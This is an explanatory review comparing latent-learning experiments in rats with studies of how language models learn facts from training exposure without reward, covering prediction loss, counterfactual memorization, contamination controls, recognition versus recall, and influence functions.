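# Evidence that language models learn from exposure without direct reward or feedback

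## Learning without reward, and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, based on the text so far. Developers build one by running a neural network over a very large body of writing and adjusting the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until its predictions improve. For most of that process, nobody judges anything the model writes. *Exposure* means text or experience that appears in a model's training data or prompt, with no score attached to the model's own behaviour. Developers usually add scores later, which raises the question of how much the model had already learned from exposure alone.

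Psychologists argued about a similar question in animals from 1929 until the early 1950s, mostly using experiments with rats in mazes. They used the term *latent learning* for learning that happens without reward and shows in behaviour only when a later task requires it.

### The maze experiments

In 1929, many learning theorists were behaviourists who held that an animal learns a response because a reinforcer, such as food, follows it. That year, Blodgett put hungry rats in a maze with a food box at the end and left the box empty for some of them. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of this literature, reports that the rats that found food learned the maze at the expected pace, while the others entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. When Blodgett then put food in the box for the second group, they almost immediately made nearly as few errors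 as the rats that had been fed all along.

Tolman and Honzik ran the best-known version in 1930. Doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing past the next junction. One group of hungry rats found food at the end on every trial, one group never did, and one group found nothing for ten days and then food on day 11. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching text, graphs the average number of wrong turns roughly as follows:

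| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food on every trial | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| No food until trial 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

A rat could discover the new food only on reaching the box, so trial 12 was the first on which the food could affect its wrong turns. The rats that ate on every trial were down to about 16 wrong turns by trial 6 and needed six more trials to get to 5. The late-fed rats improved as much after one meal. They could hardly have learned a long route from a single meal, so they must have known most of it already.

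Tolman concluded that learning, which is what an animal has acquired, is different from performance, which is what it does. As Ormrod (2008) summarises his view, an animal can learn without reinforcement, but reinforcement makes it more likely to display what it has learned. Ormrod adds that the rats that never found food presumably knew more than they showed. Their error counts could not reflect this knowledge because the rats never had a reason to use it.

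### Were the rats really unrewarded?

The experimenters controlled the food, but the rats may have had other rewards. When a rat reached the end box, the experimenter took it out of the maze, and a behaviourist could say that removal was itself a reward, smaller than food but enough to strengthen the right turns. The curves give this some support, because rats that never ate in the maze still cut their wrong turns from about 30 to 16. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, also describes getting out of the maze as a small reward for these rats.

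MacCorquodale and Meehl identified another possible reinforcer inside the maze. In 1951 they built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let hungry rats explore it for two days with no food or water in it. When they then started the rats from the entrance, the rats already tended to avoid the blind alleys. Croake reports that, because none of the common reinforcers was present, MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escape from a dead end had reinforced this behavior.

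Clark Hull, a leading reinforcement theorist, revised his theory under pressure from these results and added a term for incentive. In simplified form:

tendency to act = habit strength × drive × incentive

On this account, a small reward, such as removal from the maze, is enough to build the habit, and a large one, such as food, raises the incentive. Once there is food in the box, the product of habit and incentive jumps on the next trial with no new learning of the route. Tolman's theory predicts the same curve, so the day-11 result does not distinguish between the two accounts.

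Buxton improved on earlier designs in 1940. He let rats explore a 12-unit maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at varied points so that removal no longer favoured the end box. He fed them in their home cages by day. He then made them hungry, placed each one directly in the food box for a few bites, and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored did better. A general habit of avoiding dead ends could still explain this result, though, because it would help in any maze that has many of them.

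Seward's 1949 experiment is harder to explain that way. His maze was a single T with a different box at the end of each arm, so a habit of avoiding dead ends would give a rat no reason to prefer one arm to the other. Rats explored the maze for 30 minutes on each of three days. On the fourth day, after another short exploration and a wait, Seward placed each rat in one of the boxes, where it found food, and then at the start. Most of the rats that had explored the maze took the arm that led to that box, while rats that had the same treatment without the exploration did no better than chance.

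Reynolds in 1945 and Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949 repeated Blodgett's procedure but did not get his result. Croake blames their use of dry food, where Blodgett had used a wet mash, which is a possible explanation but one made after the fact. He lists six positive studies of this type, including Blodgett's, and concludes that latent learning is real when experimenters control carefully for hidden reinforcement. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to say that the experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary, or that behavioural theories could not account for them. The safer claim is that rats learned the layout of mazes when neither food nor removal from the maze favoured the right path. Exploring may be rewarding in itself to a rat, and it is hard to see how an experimenter would take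 that reward away.

### How a language model is trained

Hidden rewards are much less of a worry with a language model, because the training program computes every number that changes the weights, and its engineers can inspect those numbers. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to call them.

Training starts with prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The *prediction loss* is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

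L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss for a token is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, and 0 if it is 1.

The program then works out how each weight affected the loss and moves it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", each city name is a single token, and the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.6. The gradient pushes Canberra's raw score up in proportion to 0.8, the difference between its probability and 1, and Sydney's down in proportion to 0.6. The model's next prediction starts from the original text, with Canberra in place, so training doesn't include what would have followed if the model had written "Sydney". A model that has gone through only this stage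 is called a *base model*.

Developers then commonly fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers from people or from another model. The loss is the same as in pretraining, though usually computed only over the answer's tokens. Human judgement enters here because someone chose the demonstrations for their quality, but they were judging text that the model being trained did not write. If the demonstrations are instead the model's own answers, and developers keep only the correct ones, a score on the model's output determines what it trains on, which is an indirect form of reward.

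In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *reward* is a score of this kind, a number that rates the model's own output and is used to train it. *Feedback* is broader and covers any information about how good the model's own output was, including corrections and preference labels. When the reward is based on preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and that network's output is used as the score. When it is based on checked answers, a program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on its code.

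One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. A commercial chatbot has typically been trained through prediction, demonstrations and some form of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell at which stage it learned something just from the fact that it knows it.

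Models can also learn without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a user can put three invented words and their meanings in the prompt, and the model will use the words correctly for the rest of the conversation. It retains nothing of them in the next conversation unless another system supplies the text again. No loss or reward is applied while the model reads. However, the ability to use a prompt this way came from earlier training, which for a chatbot may have included reward for using prompts well. Information in a prompt is also often easier for a model to use than information in its weights. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) point to models that train on "X is Y's son" and then fail to conclude that Y is X's parent, but readily draw that conclusion when the sentence is in the prompt.

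### Is prediction loss a form of feedback?

The case for saying yes starts from the mechanics. Gradient training moves no weight without an error signal, and in the Canberra example the update plainly corrects the model, which had put too much on Sydney. The mathematics strengthens the case. The basic rule of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, moves the weights along the average of

R(y) · ∇ log p(y), over texts y that the model writes

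where R(y) is the reward and ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which a change of weights makes y more probable. Maximum likelihood, which is the statistician's name for minimising prediction loss, moves them along the average of

1 · ∇ log p(x), over texts x in the training data

The update in the first stage of training has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with a weight of 1 on every observed text. An engineer could run this stage on reinforcement learning code by treating human writing as the model's own output and giving every text a reward of 1.

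Those who say maximum likelihood training involves no reward point to how its gradient differs from the policy gradient. The policy gradient uses text the model wrote and weights it by how good it was. In maximum likelihood, somebody else wrote the text, and the weight is always 1, whether a sentence is true or false, so nothing the model did is scored.

One objection is that maximum likelihood can also be written as an average over the model's own samples, with each sample y weighted by q(y)/p(y), where q(y) is the probability of y in the data and p(y) is its probability under the model. This requires the model to give some probability to every text that occurs in the data. The weight then depends on what the model wrote, and it is higher for text that is more common in the data than in the model's output. The identity is correct, but ordinary training draws no samples from the model and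 has no separate score for them. Even in this form, a sample gets a high weight only for resembling the data.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a model's output. Prediction loss is feedback on the output if that includes a table of probabilities, but not if it means only text or actions. It seems best to keep the name "prediction loss" and reserve "reward" for scores on what a model writes or does. Similarly, a rat in an empty maze may well be correcting its expectations at every corner, but we would hardly call those corrections rewards.

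Prediction loss does give the model feedback on every token, which matters when interpreting the evidence. If a training document states a fact, knowing that fact helps the model predict the document. A model that later repeats the fact has therefore learned it without reward, but has also learned what it was trained to learn, whereas the rats had no comparable training objective.

### Three questions that the studies answer

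It follows that "do language models learn without reward?" is too coarse, and the experiments on it address at least three separate matters.

In a general sense, language models do learn without reward on their actions. A base model has had no such reward, and it can answer questions and continue stories. Experiments are needed to show that a model learned a particular piece of knowledge from particular text.

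A harder question is whether language models learn things that the prediction task did not require. Lampinen and colleagues call this latent learning and compare it to experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, then rushed to the right place once they needed it. The results that Croake collects are more mixed. In 1940, Spence and Lippitt's rats chose correctly on their first test but failed to switch sides the next day, when the experimenters changed their need. In 1947, Kendler's twelve rats showed no significant effect. For a language model, the test might use a training document stating that Plato taught Aristotle. Training makes the model good at predicting whom Plato taught, but Lampinen and colleagues argue that learning in the weights generally does not extend to the reverse question of who taught Aristotle.

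Another question is whether models learn from their own unscored activity. A rat in an empty maze chooses its turns and finds out where they lead, whereas a model predicting text makes no such choices. The nearest equivalent is a model that acts in an environment, or trains on text it has written, without anyone scoring the result. Researchers have built language-model versions of the maze design to test this. Of the three questions, this is the closest to what Tolman studied, and the facts a model learns from books are not evidence either way.

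## What would show that exposure caused the learning

Seward could tell that exploring had taught his rats something because he compared them with rats that had not explored. A claim about a language model needs the same kind of comparison. If a model correctly answers a question about a document in its training data, it may have learned the answer from that document or elsewhere, inferred it, or guessed. To tell whether it learned from the document, we need to know how the model would have scored if it had been trained without that document.

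The effect of exposure to some material m is therefore a difference between two situations:

effect(m) = E[score | m in the training data] − E[score | m left out, all else the same]

E stands for the expected value, here the average over many training runs. The starting weights and the order of the documents vary randomly between runs, so two models trained on identical data will still answer some questions differently. A model either trained on the material or did not, so no single model can provide both terms, and an experimenter always has to estimate at least one. The most direct estimate comes from an *unexposed control*, a model that went through the same training without the material.

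### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave a formal version of this difference for single documents. For a document x in a dataset D:

mem(x) = (average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that contain x) − (average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that do not)

S is a random subset of D, A is the training procedure, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets and gave each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to make an estimate for each of some two million documents. Training a separate pair of models for every document would have taken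 far too much computation, and random differences between the two models would have obscured the effect of one document.

An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not seen it. A news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and a templated notice about stock options scored 0.036. The models may well have learned a lot from such notices, but the dataset held many near-copies, so a model that missed one notice had usually seen others and could predict the text anyway. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). To test whether a model learned a fact from exposure, an experimenter therefore has to remove every document that states the fact.

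Predicting a training document well is a narrow skill. Zhang and colleagues also define *counterfactual influence*, the difference in accuracy on one text between models trained with and without another text. This comes closer to learning in the ordinary sense. They found large influences mostly between near-copies. Training on one news story raised accuracy on a duplicate by 38 points, while training on a report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on a differently written report of the same recall by less than 4. Their models had only about 112 million parameters, and they suspect that larger ones would show strong influence between texts that share a meaning but few words.

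The definition is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) object that an average over many training runs describes what a type of model tends to memorize, not what a particular model memorized. Their alternative uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved during a single run. They measure how much the model improves on a batch of text from just before it trains on the batch to a later checkpoint, then subtract its improvement over the same period on text it never trained on. This method, which economists call *difference in differences*, assumes that the model would have improved equally on both sets of text if it had trained on neither, and that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. It gives an average for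 the batch, not an estimate for each document.

Pretraining studies rarely include a control model that wasn't trained on the text being studied, because each control requires a full training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained an open model of about 1.5 billion parameters with 1.8% of its training data altered, and used the original model as the control for all ten. The text for one experiment could in principle change the result of another, so they tested for interactions by training existing checkpoints further on the experimental data. The interactions were negligible.

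### A worked example

The subtraction that Lesci and colleagues use also works for facts and test questions. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher makes up 400 facts of the same kind, picks 200 at random, and trains a model on documents that state those 200. A control model gets the same training without those documents. Both models then answer a four-choice question about each of the 400 facts.

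| | 200 exposed facts | 200 matched unexposed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 58% | 31% |
| Unexposed control | 27% | 26% |

The exposed model beats the control by 31 points on the facts in its documents. It also beats the control by 5 points on facts that neither model has seen, which it can't owe to having read them. It may have picked up the style of the documents, or the 5 points may be noise. If we assume that whatever produced them helped equally on the exposed facts, we can subtract it:

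(58 − 27) − (31 − 26) = 26 points

For an approximate 95% margin, we add the sampling variances of the four scores, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

1.96 × √[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.31 × 0.69 + 0.27 × 0.73 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 200] ≈ 0.13

The estimate is therefore 26 points, give or take 13. This margin assumes that all 800 answers are independent. Both models answered the same questions, which would usually make the true margin narrower, but a model may learn or miss all the facts in one document together, which would make it wider. The margin also excludes variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

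In a real experiment, the second subtraction removes almost all of the apparent gain. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on generated documents about fictional events, but left out all documents about a third of the events. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions rose from 31.9% to 45.3% for the events it had read about, and from 30.5% to 43.4% for the events it had not. The difference in differences is about half a point, well within the margin of about 5 points given by the formula above.

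A smaller model that trained only on ordinary web text did not improve, so the fictional documents probably did cause the gain. But almost none of the gain came from the facts of a particular event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model learned mostly general patterns in the documents. They also suspect that documents about different events overlapped more than intended, in which case the training documents partly revealed some of the held-back facts.

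### Rival explanations and their controls

A model that answers correctly after exposure may have known the answers already. Testing a control that starts from the same base model measures this *prior knowledge* directly, and using invented facts removes most of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had the model that wrote their questions try to answer them without the documents, and kept only the questions it couldn't answer. Researchers who don't use a control often assume that it would have scored zero. Lesci and colleagues point out that extraction tests, which count a text as memorized if the model completes it word for word, rely on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but doubtful for a short or predictable one. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, which repeated earlier work, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word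 even though none had appeared in that exact form in its training data.

*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is a kind of exposure. A model that has seen a test question with its answer has learned something, but it may have learned nothing from the documents the experimenter wants to credit. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary training measurements don't reveal contamination because the loss falls and the test score rises, just as they would with a real improvement. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much contamination inflates scores by inserting benchmark questions with their answers into pretraining data. Four repetitions produced about 1 point of overfitting, and 144 repetitions produced 19 points.

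Experimenters can guard against contamination by writing the test after collecting the training data, or by holding back altered versions of the questions. They can also search for overlap between the training data and the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a search of 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities of meaning. Such a search covers only the text it compares, so it can't rule out contamination in a base model whose pretraining data is secret. That is a serious worry with well-known mathematics benchmarks.

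Guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test only if all four options are plausible. One question in FictionalQA asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person's name, so anyone can answer without having read about the phenomenon. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions. The model got 540 questions wrong before training and right afterwards. It had initially preferred "Western and Eastern" in 147 of them, so some of its progress may have come from learning to reject an odd phrase. Using wrong options of the same type as the right answer reduces this problem, and measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it is 25%.

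A model can also reach an answer through *associative cues*. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a model that never reads that eagles have wings but can infer it because the other birds in its training data have them. In one version of their test, the wrong options came from the same branch of the category tree as the right one and so shared its associations, and scores fell. The model had learned the associations from exposure, but a study would have overstated what it learned if it had treated the higher score without such options as evidence that the model recalled or deduced the specific fact.

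A better answer format can also raise scores. Researchers can detect this by including matched unexposed facts, as in the worked example, but many studies compare two whole models and have no such check. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its fine-tuned descendants, which outscored it by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared when they gave every model the same brief reinforcement learning before testing, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's own questions, with a reward in the second stage for agreeing with the majority of the model's answers.

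Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. If so, earlier studies mistook *elicitation* of an ability the model already had for *acquisition* of a new one. One family of descendants, which had trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead. But the preparation is itself training with reward, so it could have taught the base model something. Models scored almost as well on a held-out half of one benchmark as on the half used for preparation, so they had not simply memorized answers to particular questions, but their reasoning may have improved.

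Difference in differences doesn't solve the elicitation problem when the facts are real. A base model may have learned a fact in pretraining but be unable to produce it until it is exposed to a few more documents. The improvement would then be limited to the exposed facts, just as if the model had learned them for the first time. Experimenters can avoid this by using material that was not available during pretraining. Otherwise, they can try to elicit any existing knowledge from the control by giving it the same instructions and worked examples, and many attempts at each question, as in pass@k.

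Finally, *feedback* can enter a study through the experimenter's choices, even if no reward ever changes the weights. Suppose someone trains 20 models, none of which has learned anything, and tests each on 200 four-choice questions. Their true accuracy is 25%, but the best of them will score about 31% by luck. An experimenter who reports that model has used test scores to select it. The same thing happens when someone uses test scores to pick a checkpoint or a learning rate. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists the reuse of test sets among the flaws that undermine comparisons, and recommends keeping tuning data separate from test data.

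Feedback can even determine how much exposure a model gets. In another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, an algorithm checked the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts every 1,000 training steps and adjusted how often those facts appeared in the data. The weights changed only through prediction loss, and the final model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. It's fair to say that the model learned the facts from text, but the process wasn't free of feedback, because the amount of that text it got depended on its results.

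### What a failed test can mean

A model can fail a test and still have learned from the material. The test may be too small to detect the effect. With the margin in the worked example, an experimenter would usually miss a true effect of 8 points. The model may also have forgotten what it learned. Lesci and colleagues found that models in the open Pythia family memorized every batch to some degree when they trained on it, but for many batches the researchers could detect no effect by the end of the first pass through the data.

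The test may also ask for something the material could not have taught. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, makes this point about its own design. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement shows only that the agent had nothing to transfer. But an agent may improve merely by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires. In a useful test, the tasks share some of what must be learned but not the whole procedure, and the designers should specify in advance what ought to carry over.

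Even for a simple fact, whether a model appears to have learned it depends on how it is tested. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to just before the answer, then either let it continue the text or asked it the question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in both directions, for example where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. By the first test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

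Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9% when open questions followed the direction of the article and 74% when they reversed it. When the models only had to recognize the answer in multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13. Researchers who used only open questions would have concluded that the models had partly failed to learn the reverse relation, and they would have missed the difficulty with recall if they had used only multiple choice.

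Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from the surrounding text, but they had no models that hadn't seen the articles, so they can't show how often such a model would have completed the sentence correctly.

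Using a fact is different from recalling or recognizing it. Lampinen and colleagues trained models on codebooks, which are tables that assign an output symbol to each input symbol, and on messages encoded with them. Some pairs of symbols appeared in a codebook but never in the training messages encoded with it. The models could recite the codebooks, and they could use those pairs to encode new messages when the codebook was in the prompt, but they almost always failed without it. Testing only whether the models could use the pairs without the codebook would therefore have missed most of the learning that a recall test would have detected.

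### Criteria for judging a design

A study makes a stronger case that exposure caused the learning if:

- an unexposed control differs from the exposed model only in the material under test;
- the experimenters have removed other statements of the same information, and the test itself, from the training data;
- the model does better on the exposed material than on matched material that it never saw;
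- nobody used the model's test scores to choose its data, settings or checkpoint;
- both models had the same help in showing what they knew, with separate tests of recall, recognition and use;
- there are enough questions and repeated training runs to tell the effect from noise.

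## Evidence from the training data of existing models

Every control model requires another training run, so many researchers work with existing models instead. They count how often a fact appears in the training text, then test whether the model can recall it. This lets them study ordinary text and much larger models than they could afford to train. But without a control model, they have to compare different facts within one model, and common facts differ from rare ones in other ways besides frequency.

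### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in several large training datasets were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

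A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of the information needed. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have had only about three that answered it.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against the accuracy of human raters who could see the background text. The raters were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were probably not badly worded. But because the raters could read the answers, we can't tell from their accuracy whether rare facts are harder to remember.

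Kandpal and colleagues also sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, removed all the relevant documents, which made up about 30% of the dataset, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that had had many relevant documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had had few. The new model had also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues examined only the questions whose documents they had removed, so we can't subtract this general decline, but it is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

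### Learning and forgetting between checkpoints

A search for names misses a lot of relevant text. For example, a Wikipedia article on the American footballer Josh Allen refers to his team as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also uses "Buffalo" for the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia using Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker that uses context, and a program that groups phrases referring to the same thing. A language model judged more than 97% of the passages that the resulting index returned for a given entity to be relevant, compared with as few as 27% of those from a case-insensitive search for names and aliases.

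Gottesman and colleagues then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on this text alone and saved about 4,000 checkpoints, so they could look up which facts appeared in a model's training data between any two checkpoints. Accuracy tracked the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked the number that mentioned either one or the number of people who viewed the Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

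To follow individual facts, the researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong in one test and right in the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. Both learning and forgetting were more common for facts that appeared in more passages. The model still learned 8% of the facts in the rarest group, which appeared in 1 to 10 passages, and it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000.

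Some of this forgetting is a consequence of the measure. A fact can count as forgotten only if the model got it right earlier, and the model got more of the frequent facts right. The learning figures cover only facts that appeared between the two tests. Without the same figures for facts that did not appear, we can't tell how much of the 8% came from training on those passages and how much from general improvement or lucky guesses.

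The wording of a passage seems to matter too. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, the model was more often right about those whose passages named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". This difference can't explain why the model learned some of the rarest facts and missed others, since their passages always named both entities.

Gottesman and colleagues also measured how easily a false statement in the prompt could change the model's answer. They gave it a prompt such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model repeated the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had frequently appeared together in training. This effect of exposure would not show up in a simple count of right answers.

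### What else comes with frequency

Facts that appear often tend to be worded in more ways and to appear alongside related facts that help a model infer them. They may also be easier to guess. A model that knows nothing about a person can often get their country right by naming a large one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts even though no training passage matched both the subject and the answer. Christoph and colleagues attributed this to such guesses and to transfer from related facts.

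Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in five datasets. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Facts that are common in one dataset therefore tend to be common in the others, and probably also in the material that developers use for later training, so researchers can't isolate the effect of exposure by switching datasets. To vary only the number of exposures, they have to insert invented facts into the training data a chosen number of times.

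### Recognition comes before recall

Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognize facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied which ability appears first. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on the sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. To test recall, they asked for the cure. To test recognition, they named a substance, sometimes the wrong one, and asked whether it was the cure.

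In every model family, at both sizes, recognition came before recall. The gap usually closed with enough exposure, and it was not visible in the training loss. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every sentence, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The models had learned to answer questions in earlier training, which may have included reward, but they learned these facts from plain statements.

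Davidson and colleagues looked for the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They had no access to the training data, so they assumed that people write more about stock prices than about lottery numbers, and more about recent events than old ones. For the least covered events, the models could neither recall nor recognize the answer. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with more still they could do both.

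The size of the gap depends on how we allow for guessing. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its average on the recognition questions was 84%, but a model that guessed would get 50%. If GPT 5.4 recognized some scores and guessed the rest, it recognized

(0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 68%

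The gap is then 18 points instead of 34. It could be smaller still, because a model may reject an implausible score without having learned the right one.

### Which stage of training was responsible?

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 have presumably gone through training with reward, so their knowledge of basketball scores could come partly from feedback. This objection doesn't apply to BLOOM or Gottesman and colleagues' models, which are base models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models before and after later stages of training.

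Researchers gave 13 base models phrases of the form "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, and one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

| Base model | Training data ends | Implied current year |
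|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |
| OLMo2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 |

The average error is 0.85 years, only somewhat better than the 1.15 years that would come from guessing 2023 for every model. Guessing does this well because all the cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023. Stronger evidence is that the two groups don't overlap. The implied year was 2019 or 2020 for every model with a 2020 cutoff, and 2021 or later for every model with a 2023 cutoff.

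The best evidence comes from OLMo2, whose developers pretrained it on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one. Between these stages, the year implied by the 1B model moved from 2021 to 2023, and the year implied by the 7B model moved from 2022 to 2024. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the two collections. The year implied by these counts also moved later, from 2020 to 2024 for exact matches to the test phrase. Neither stage involved scoring the models' output, so the models learned the date from verb tenses in ordinary text.

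Asking directly for the year gave a different result. The OLMo2 1B base model's answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years with the wording of the prompt. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model consistently answered 2023. This answer largely followed the demonstrations rather than a date the model already had. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the demonstrations, the model answered 2223, while its verb tenses still implied 2022. When they removed the examples that contained years, the model settled on 2021, which it presumably got from pretraining.

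### Tracing an answer back to documents

Counting relevant text works when researchers know what to look for, but it is less useful for a skill such as arithmetic, where almost any text could be relevant. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which documents are relevant.

The method estimates what would happen if developers left out one document and trained the model again. Training on a document pushes the weights in some direction, and some direction of change would make the answer more probable. If the two agree, the document probably helped. In simplified form:

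influence of document z on answer q ≈ g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the prediction loss on the document and on the answer. H describes how steeply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move in each direction, so its inverse scales down changes that would sharply raise that loss. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

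In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, responded to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answers. For the factual questions, they found the answer in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, which had been given more obscure questions. For the mathematics questions, they found it in 7.4% of cases with the smaller model and none with the larger.

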